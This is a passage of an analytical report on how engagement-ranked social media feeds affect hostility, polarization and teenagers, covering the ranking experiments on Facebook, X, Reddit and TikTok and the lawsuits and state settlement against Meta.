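This equals 1.7R when x is about 0.41. To account for the difference, the measures would have had to remove 41% of the untrustworthy share on Facebook but only 17% on Instagram. The Facebook figure is high but not absurd, since Facebook credited one measure with a similar cut in views of misinformation, though not in misinformation's share of all views in groups.

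The random assignment is still valid despite the criticism. Both groups used Facebook in the same weeks, so the study is a fair test of the feed Facebook ran that autumn. It is weaker evidence about the feed Facebook ran in 2018 or 2019, when its researchers wrote most of their warnings.

### Switching the algorithm on

Another reason turning off a ranked feed might change nothing is that the feed may already have had its effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,965 American users of X in the summer of 2023. The researchers paid people to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for seven weeks. Because 24% had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

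Switching the ranking algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how much people's answers normally vary, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 SD small. Switching it on also moved answers on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, even though that part of the experiment included three times as many people.

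Gauthier and colleagues found a likely explanation in the accounts people followed. The ranked feed led some users to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in the chronological feed too. If Facebook's ranking had influenced which accounts users followed in the same way by 2020, three months without it would not have reversed those choices.

This weakens the 2020 result as a defense of ranking, but it isn't evidence of the harms described in the leaked files. A change in political opinion isn't necessarily harmful, and neither switch significantly affected polarization or well-being. X's feed may also reflect company choices other than the pursuit of engagement, so the experiment can't show that ranking by predicted replies or likes caused the change in opinion.

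### What engagement ranking selects

Facebook's researchers argued that the formula favored anger and hostility. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested the same claim on Twitter in February 2023 in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets in the user's ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated both sets of tweets in mixed order.

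| What users reported | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
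| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

The last row is the most relevant to the disclosed objectives. Twitter's software ranked political tweets by predicted engagement and selected ones that users said they wanted less. This is direct evidence that predicted engagement can be a poor proxy for what users value. But the difference was small, and users slightly preferred the ranked selection for tweets in general.

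Ranking posts by what users say they want may not solve the problem either. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side hardly changed. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a company with thousands of tweets to choose from might do better.

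X's ranked feed also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so this comparison changed the pool of posts as well as their order. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, avoided this problem by considering only posts from followed accounts. They asked 715 American users which values mattered to them, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to detect those values in posts. The accounts people followed tended to express the users' own values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended slightly the other way, with a correlation of −0.15. In a repeat of the study, the mismatch held for Democrats but not for Republicans.

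Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies fitted less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values on average. The code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, which is close to the 30 points Facebook gave a significant comment in 2018. If people often reply to argue, both formulas would count an argument as a strong sign of interest. But Epstein and colleagues did not test this by changing the weight given to replies, and they recorded only 961 usable actions by 149 people, probably including few replies.

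It is also uncertain whether hostile posts get more engagement than other political posts. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that people shared posts about the opposing side roughly twice as often as posts about their own, but this was a correlation. A later experiment on X found that posts combining several kinds of partisan hostility got no more engagement than moderate political posts, while political posts as a whole got more than nonpolitical ones. Engagement ranking might therefore increase hostility on X largely by showing people more politics.

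### Moving hostile posts up and down

That later experiment also tested whether the posts changed people's attitudes. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that rearranged X's ranked feed as it loaded. The final version appeared in *Science* in November 2025, but most of the figures below come from a fuller draft, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

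The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. The software treated posts with at least four of these features as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants normally saw.

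After three days of ordinary use, the extension changed some participants' feeds for a week:

- In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half of them, who then saw 91% less of this material than the rest.
- In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts to the feeds of half, who saw 23% more.

Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. While using X, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness almost 4 points lower. These effects on emotions had disappeared by the time of the post-experiment survey.

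This is good evidence that the order of posts can change attitudes because the participants, unlike people who give up Facebook, couldn't easily guess how they were expected to change. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* explains that they knew the extension would alter their feeds, but not in which direction. Afterwards, 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience.

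The size of the effect is less certain. The margins of error run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling, so either effect could be trivial. Oddly, a 23% increase in hostile posts also had about as large an effect as a 91% decrease. The added posts may have been more extreme, or the two estimates may be imprecise.

In the 2020 Facebook study, Guess and colleagues replaced the whole ranking with a sort by time, which removed some bad posts and let in others. Piccardi and colleagues kept X's ranking and moved only hostile posts. A comment published by Science Media Centre Spain says the X experiment directly challenges the Facebook study, but this difference makes the results easier to reconcile than that suggests. A change aimed at hostile posts can work even if a return to chronological order doesn't. By the same reasoning, the X experiment shows that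 hostile posts affect people, but not that engagement ranking is to blame for all the hostile posts they see.

The two versions of the paper report different effects on people's use of X. The draft reports no significant change in visits, time spent, or rates of liking and reposting. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the published version reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they reacted to a slightly higher share of what they saw.

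### Five alternative rankings for six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer experiment, run on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension showed 9,386 American adults either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, assigned at random. Three of the alternatives came from a competition among researchers.

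| Alternative | What it did | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
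| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources of varied politics | −0.044 SD |

On average, the five alternatives reduced polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly toward their own. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

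Only the two Uprank rankings left the pool of posts unchanged, so they come closest to testing whether the ranking objective causes the harm. Ranking toxic posts lower seemed to help, but the difference between the two rankings was not statistically significant.

Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Unfamiliar news and surprising political opinions may improve people's view of their opponents even if they aren't pleasant to read.

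Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise on X suggests that a company can sometimes reduce hostility and increase usage at the same time, and that X's normal ranking wasn't maximizing the time these users spent there.

Stray and colleagues call the effects on engagement small, but a product manager at Meta might disagree about Facebook, where the loss is about 22 seconds a day. That would be 0.9% for somebody who spends 40 minutes a day on the site. Meta shelved hidden like counts after a loss of 0.29%.

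The immediate loss may overstate the long-term one, however. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed several quality penalties for a random group of users. After a month, these users were viewing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. In a two-week launch test, the penalties would have looked like a loss.

### What these trials could not measure

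All of these experiments changed only a few people's feeds, so, like Facebook's own 2018 tests, they couldn't detect changes in what publishers and politicians wrote. The most serious complaints to Facebook were about those changes.

An invented example shows how much an experiment could miss. Suppose 10% of published posts are hostile when nobody ranks by engagement. A platform then introduces a formula that shows hostile posts at 1.5 times their share of published posts, and publishers respond by making 20% of their posts hostile.

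- A user with the ranked feed now sees 30% hostile posts.
- A user whom researchers move to a neutral feed sees 20%.
- Before the formula, everybody saw 10%.

The experiment would show a difference of 10 percentage points, when the formula had added 20. An experiment can also understate the effect if people with calmer feeds still get angry replies from friends without them.

Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a whole platform adopted one of their rankings, because creators would then have a reason to be constructive. That is plausible, but Facebook had similar hopes for its 2018 formula, and creators might game a measure of compassion too.

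Piccardi, Milli and Stray and their colleagues also all recruited adults, whereas the lawsuits involve teenagers. Their extensions worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones. They tested largely text feeds and mostly measured political feelings. None of the experiments changed how much body-focused content a teenager saw on Instagram, or tested whether an endless feed of short videos kept someone awake. For TikTok, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 tests and found partisan differences in what the app recommended, but they used automated accounts, so they could not measure effects on mood or sleep.

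Averages can also hide harm to a minority. In Meta's study of body image, about 19% of the teenagers often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. If a change in ranking improved well-being by 0.15 SD for that group and did nothing for the others, the average improvement would be about 0.03 SD. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD, which only very large experiments can detect. Finding no average effect therefore doesn't rule out harm to the people most at risk, although it isn't evidence of such harm.

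### Which disclosed claims hold up

| Claim drawn from the documents | Judgment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking favors angry, hostile posts | Supported on Twitter | Users rated the ranked tweets as angrier and more hostile |
| Predicted engagement differs from what users value | Supported for political posts | Users wanted the ranked political tweets less |
| A high weight on comments rewards arguments | Plausible but not tested | Replies fit people's values less well than likes do, but no outside experiment changed the weight |
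| Hostile posts make users more hostile | Supported, with a small effect | Moving such posts on X changed feelings by about two degrees |
| Facebook's ranking made its users more polarized | Weakened for short-term effects | Three months without it changed nothing detectable |
| A chronological feed would be safer | Weakened | Untrustworthy content took up a larger share of it |
| Safer ranking reduces usage | Mixed | Time fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X |
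| The formula changed what publishers and parties post | Not tested | Creators had no reason to respond to these trials |
| Ranking harms teenagers' mental health or causes compulsive use | Not tested | No trial measured either in teenagers |

The evidence is strongest for claims about what the software selects and weakest for claims about lasting injury. For adults, there is some reason to doubt a large average effect on well-being. Six months of alternative rankings made no detectable difference to it, and Facebook's own 2018 comparison of people with and without the MSI ranking found none either. Those results don't show that Instagram's ranking is safe for a vulnerable 14-year-old.

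A company could test the effect on creators by changing the ranking for everybody in some countries, leaving it alone in others, and comparing what politicians and publishers post over the following year. Researchers with a browser extension can't do this, because they can only change the feeds of people who install it.

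## What the courts did with the documents and what is still secret

The states suing Meta could win their deception claims without proving that its ranking formula harmed anyone. Those claims depended on what Meta had told the public and, in some states, on whether the speakers knew their statements were misleading. Internal documents can be fairly direct evidence on both points, but they can't show how a feed affected a teenager's mood.

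### How Section 230 kept ranking out of the design claims

Section 230, a 1996 US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Choosing and ordering other people's posts resembles an editor's work, so a claim about a feed is harder to bring than one about a beauty filter the company made itself. In October 2024, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers therefore limited the states' design claims to a few features that did not include the feed.

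Meta tried to use Section 230 to end the whole case. When it appealed, the federal appeals court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the question at that stage, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that had filed a brief against Meta's position. The court therefore did not decide whether the law protects a feed ranked by engagement.

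Meta also argued that the states had to separate the harm done by those few features from the harm done by social media in general. The judge did not accept this as a reason to end the case early, so the states could have argued the point at trial.

The states' privacy claims dealt more directly with the ranking models, but they concerned whose data Meta used to train them rather than what the ranking formula rewards. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts the collection of data from children under 13, and the states alleged that Meta used such data to train its recommendation algorithms. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a Meta witness confirmed that the company trains machine-learning models on all users' data, including teenagers'. Meta replied that it does not train on data it keeps from accounts it has flagged as possibly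 belonging to children.

### What the documents were evidence of

On June 29, 2026, the judge denied Meta's request to end the case without a trial. The states had evidence of more than 100 statements they considered deceptive, and Meta offered seven defenses.

| Meta's argument | Why the judge left the claim for trial |
|---|---|
| The statements were true, because social media addiction is not a recognized disorder | Listeners might take "not addictive" to mean that Meta had not designed its apps for compulsive use |
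| The speakers did not know that the statements were false | Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Antigone Davis, the head of safety, may have known about the problem personally |
| The states had no surveys showing how consumers understood the statements | The meaning of "I disagree with calling our products addictive" is plain |
| The law protects statements to Congress and to a coroner's court | The states had evidence that Meta also spread these statements to the public |
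| Ninety-five statements were not made in the course of commerce | Meta's main trade is letting people use its apps in exchange for their data |
| Four statements were opinions, which the First Amendment protects | The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, and these may qualify |
| Sixty-two statements were vague promotional talk | Some may be deceptive in context |

The internal documents mattered most for the second defense. Meta argued that what some employees believed did not count as the knowledge of the executives who spoke in public. The states answered with emails that those executives had sent or received. In 2019 Zuckerberg received an email, copied to Mosseri and others, with statistics on problematic use and "increasing scientific evidence" that Facebook harmed well-being. Davis had written an email about "issues we are seeing crop up, such as around addiction".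 A cautious email to Zuckerberg is better evidence of what he knew than a much harsher remark in a staff chat he never saw.

Other documents concerned intent. One employee wrote that the product "exploits weaknesses in the human psychology to promote product engagement". Another document described teenagers as sensitive to the "feel good effects of dopamine" and added, "This presents opportunities for us." In deciding only whether the claim could go to trial, the judge read the evidence in the states' favor and found enough evidence of intent to meet the strictest standard in any of the states' laws.

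The states also wanted Meta to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which made its reasons for wanting teenage users relevant. Strategy documents discussed showing teenagers fewer ads on Reels to increase their engagement and "maximize long-term revenue growth". Zuckerberg testified that teenagers bring in less than 1% of advertising revenue. If Meta deliberately held back ads, that low figure was partly a result of that choice and doesn't show that teenagers were unimportant to the business.

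Some documents helped Meta. The states argued that when users changed their date of birth to one under 13, Meta knew they were children. Meta produced an employee's message reporting that 70% of the accounts with this change seemed to be used by people who were involved in fraud and wanted Meta to delete the accounts. The judge also left the question of what Meta knew for trial, although she noted that Meta did not claim this explanation covered every account.

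She did not find that Meta had deceived anyone, and she declined to rule on particular statements because neither side had given her the full list of those at issue. She ruled for the states on one point, that Meta had not met COPPA's requirements for notifying parents and getting their consent, but whether Meta had to meet those requirements remained open.

### Verdicts, judgments and settlements

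In the first Los Angeles trial, the jury found on March 25, 2026 that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn Kaley of the risks of using their platforms. It awarded her $6 million. According to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026), $3 million was compensation and the rest was punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) gives Meta's share as 70%. The verdict concerned one woman's use of whole products, so it doesn't show whether ranking by predicted engagement harms young people in general.

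A California judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, as ABC News reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube appealed as well, according to a brief radio report, NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

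Later test cases ended without verdicts. In July a Florida teenager dropped a case against Meta days before trial, after the other three companies had settled, as Constantin reported in *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (2026). The second Los Angeles trial, involving two teenagers, reached jury selection on October 28. Meta settled with one of them shortly beforehand and with the other teenager two days later, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). Snap, the last defendant, settled on November 2, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026). The first school district chosen for trial has also settled with all four companies, but thousands of other claims remain.

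In a separate case brought by the state, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta on March 24 to pay $375 million for misleading users about the safety of its platforms, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Associated Press' *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that state investigators posed as children and recorded the sexual solicitations they received and Meta's response. That evidence is about strangers contacting children and reveals little about how Meta ranks posts.

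In August a New Mexico court entered a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta, according to EPIC, which does not say whether the sum includes the jury's $375 million. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a different case, in which a jury had found that Meta misled Facebook users about the privacy of their data and the company's handling of hate speech. Claims Journal reports that Meta will appeal.

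The states' trial in Oakland began on August 18. The jury was advisory, so the judge would have made the final decision. Mosseri began testifying late on August 25, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, and the two sides announced a settlement the next day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

The settlement covers 51 attorneys general, up from the 29 who brought the Oakland case. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the payments at up to $17 billion over ten years, while EPIC and Claims Journal put the figure at $18 billion. The agreement still needed the court's approval when the states announced it.

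About 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting matching restrictions and making matching payments. California, for example, will receive $1.5 billion if they refuse and up to $2.1 billion if they agree. Some limits on teenagers' use would also become stricter if other platforms agreed to similar terms. Meta has an interest in this condition because a teenager who reaches a time limit on Instagram can open TikTok instead.

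### What the settlement does to ranking

Teenagers will be able to choose a feed that shows posts from accounts they follow in chronological order. The California Attorney General defines this non-personalized feed as "a feed that doesn't use an algorithm to target them" with content meant to keep them scrolling. The definition is loose, because sorting by time also takes an algorithm, but predictions about the user will no longer determine the order.

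The engagement-ranked feed remains the default. None of the announced terms changes its weights, removes a prediction from its formula or forbids Meta from optimizing it for sessions. Meta must "maintain, review, and improve" its existing content safety measures for teenagers. This could affect what appears in the default feed, but the commitment sets no target.

An optional feed can help only the teenagers who use it. In the 2020 experiment, a chronological feed reduced adults' time on Instagram by 10%. When hiding like counts was optional, 3.48% of young Instagram users hid them. If the same share of teenagers chose a chronological feed, and it affected them as it did adults, teenagers' total time on Instagram would fall by only about 0.35%. If half chose it, their total time would fall by 5%.

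Meta will have to show prompts with clear options to turn off autoplay and the personalized feed, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta*. Parents will also be able to make either choice the default for their child. More teenagers may well use these options than used Meta's earlier tools, which they had to find in the settings. But nobody has shown that a chronological feed is better for teenagers' well-being.

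The limits on use are much stronger than the feed option because they apply unless a parent removes them:

- Teenagers get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, or one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms.
- Meta blocks their access from midnight to 6 a.m., or from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. if other platforms agree.

Meta had earlier refused even to test a break reminder that was on by default. The night block also responds to an internal document, cited in the June order, which reported that millions of teenagers used Meta's platforms between midnight and 4 a.m. each week.

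A daily limit could weaken the incentive to rank for time spent without changing the formula. If Juan, the imaginary user from earlier examples, were 15 and always reached a two-hour limit, a ranking change that made him want another ten minutes would gain Meta no extra time. If he normally spent 46 minutes a day, the same change would still gain ten minutes. In either case, Meta would benefit from showing him more posts in the same time.

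These rules apply to users whose actual or predicted age is 13 to 17, according to the think tank AEI's analysis, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. They therefore depend on age-estimation software, and a 15-year-old whom Meta mistakes for an adult gets none of the protection.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, with "expansive access to information and resources" and the right to take concerns to the attorneys general. This gives an outsider access that researchers have never had. But the auditor could confirm that every required option works without judging whether the default feed is safe, and the announced terms don't require Meta to publish its ranking weights.

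### Whether the states settled for too little

EPIC called the settlement an improvement but objected that it leaves the underlying system "substantially intact". EPIC considers the chronological feed the strongest tool against compulsive use and thinks teenagers should not have to ask for it. Meta can also keep collecting the behavioral data that makes engagement ranking possible. EPIC added that many of the terms repeat state laws or what Meta already claimed to offer through Teen Accounts.

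EPIC is right that the ranking objective remains in place. The feed option may not be the most important term, since there is little evidence on chronological feeds for teenagers. A night block that only a parent can lift may do more for sleep. EPIC would prefer that platforms by default use only the preferences people have expressed. That would change ranking more deeply, and it has some support from the Twitter experiment by Milli and colleagues, in which sorting tweets by users' stated preferences made the feed less angry and less partisan.

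California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, defended the agreement, saying it would bring "real enforceable protections" within months. That speed matters because a ruling after trial would probably have led to appeals. The states also had a weak position on ranking because the judge had already excluded the feed from their design claims. They might not have won even an optional chronological feed in court.

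Meta would also have fought such an order on constitutional grounds. In November 2025 it sued over a California law that restricts personalized feeds for teenagers. Meta (2025) argued that its feeds are "edited compilation[s] of third-party expression", which the Supreme Court held in 2024 are protected by the First Amendment. In the settlement, Meta agreed to offer an alternative feed but did not concede that a government can make it the default. Meta still denies that it designed its platforms to addict young people and says it has taken steps to make the platforms safe.

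### What is still secret

In the June order, the judge criticized the sealing requests but unsealed only the material she cited, often just a line or two of a document. She also warned both sides that she would be stricter about future requests.

The settlements may also keep some exhibits out of public view. Lawyers usually make documents public by showing them to witnesses, but the Oakland trial lasted little more than a week and the second Los Angeles trial never got past jury selection. Disclosure has not stopped, since the judge's rejection of Meta's privilege claims brought out more files in October. Even so, much of what would settle the questions about ranking remains unknown:

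- **Current weights.** The latest known values for Facebook's reactions date from 2020. TikTok's have never become public, and Instagram's engineers have described terms in their formula without giving all the weights.
- **Full training targets**, meaning exactly what each model learns to predict.
- **Most experiment results.** Outsiders don't know how much objectionable content Facebook's stronger "bad for the world" demotion removed, or how many sessions it cost.
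- **Acceptable losses.** The largest fall in time spent that TikTok would allow from a screen-time feature is still blacked out.
- **Sealed exhibits.** Many documents in the Oakland file remain partly or wholly secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the published passages are typical.

X has published ranking code, so outsiders can study much of how its ranking system is designed without a leak or a lawsuit. But the code doesn't include managers' targets, the results of rejected experiments or internal research on harm, the kinds of information the lawsuits have revealed about Meta.
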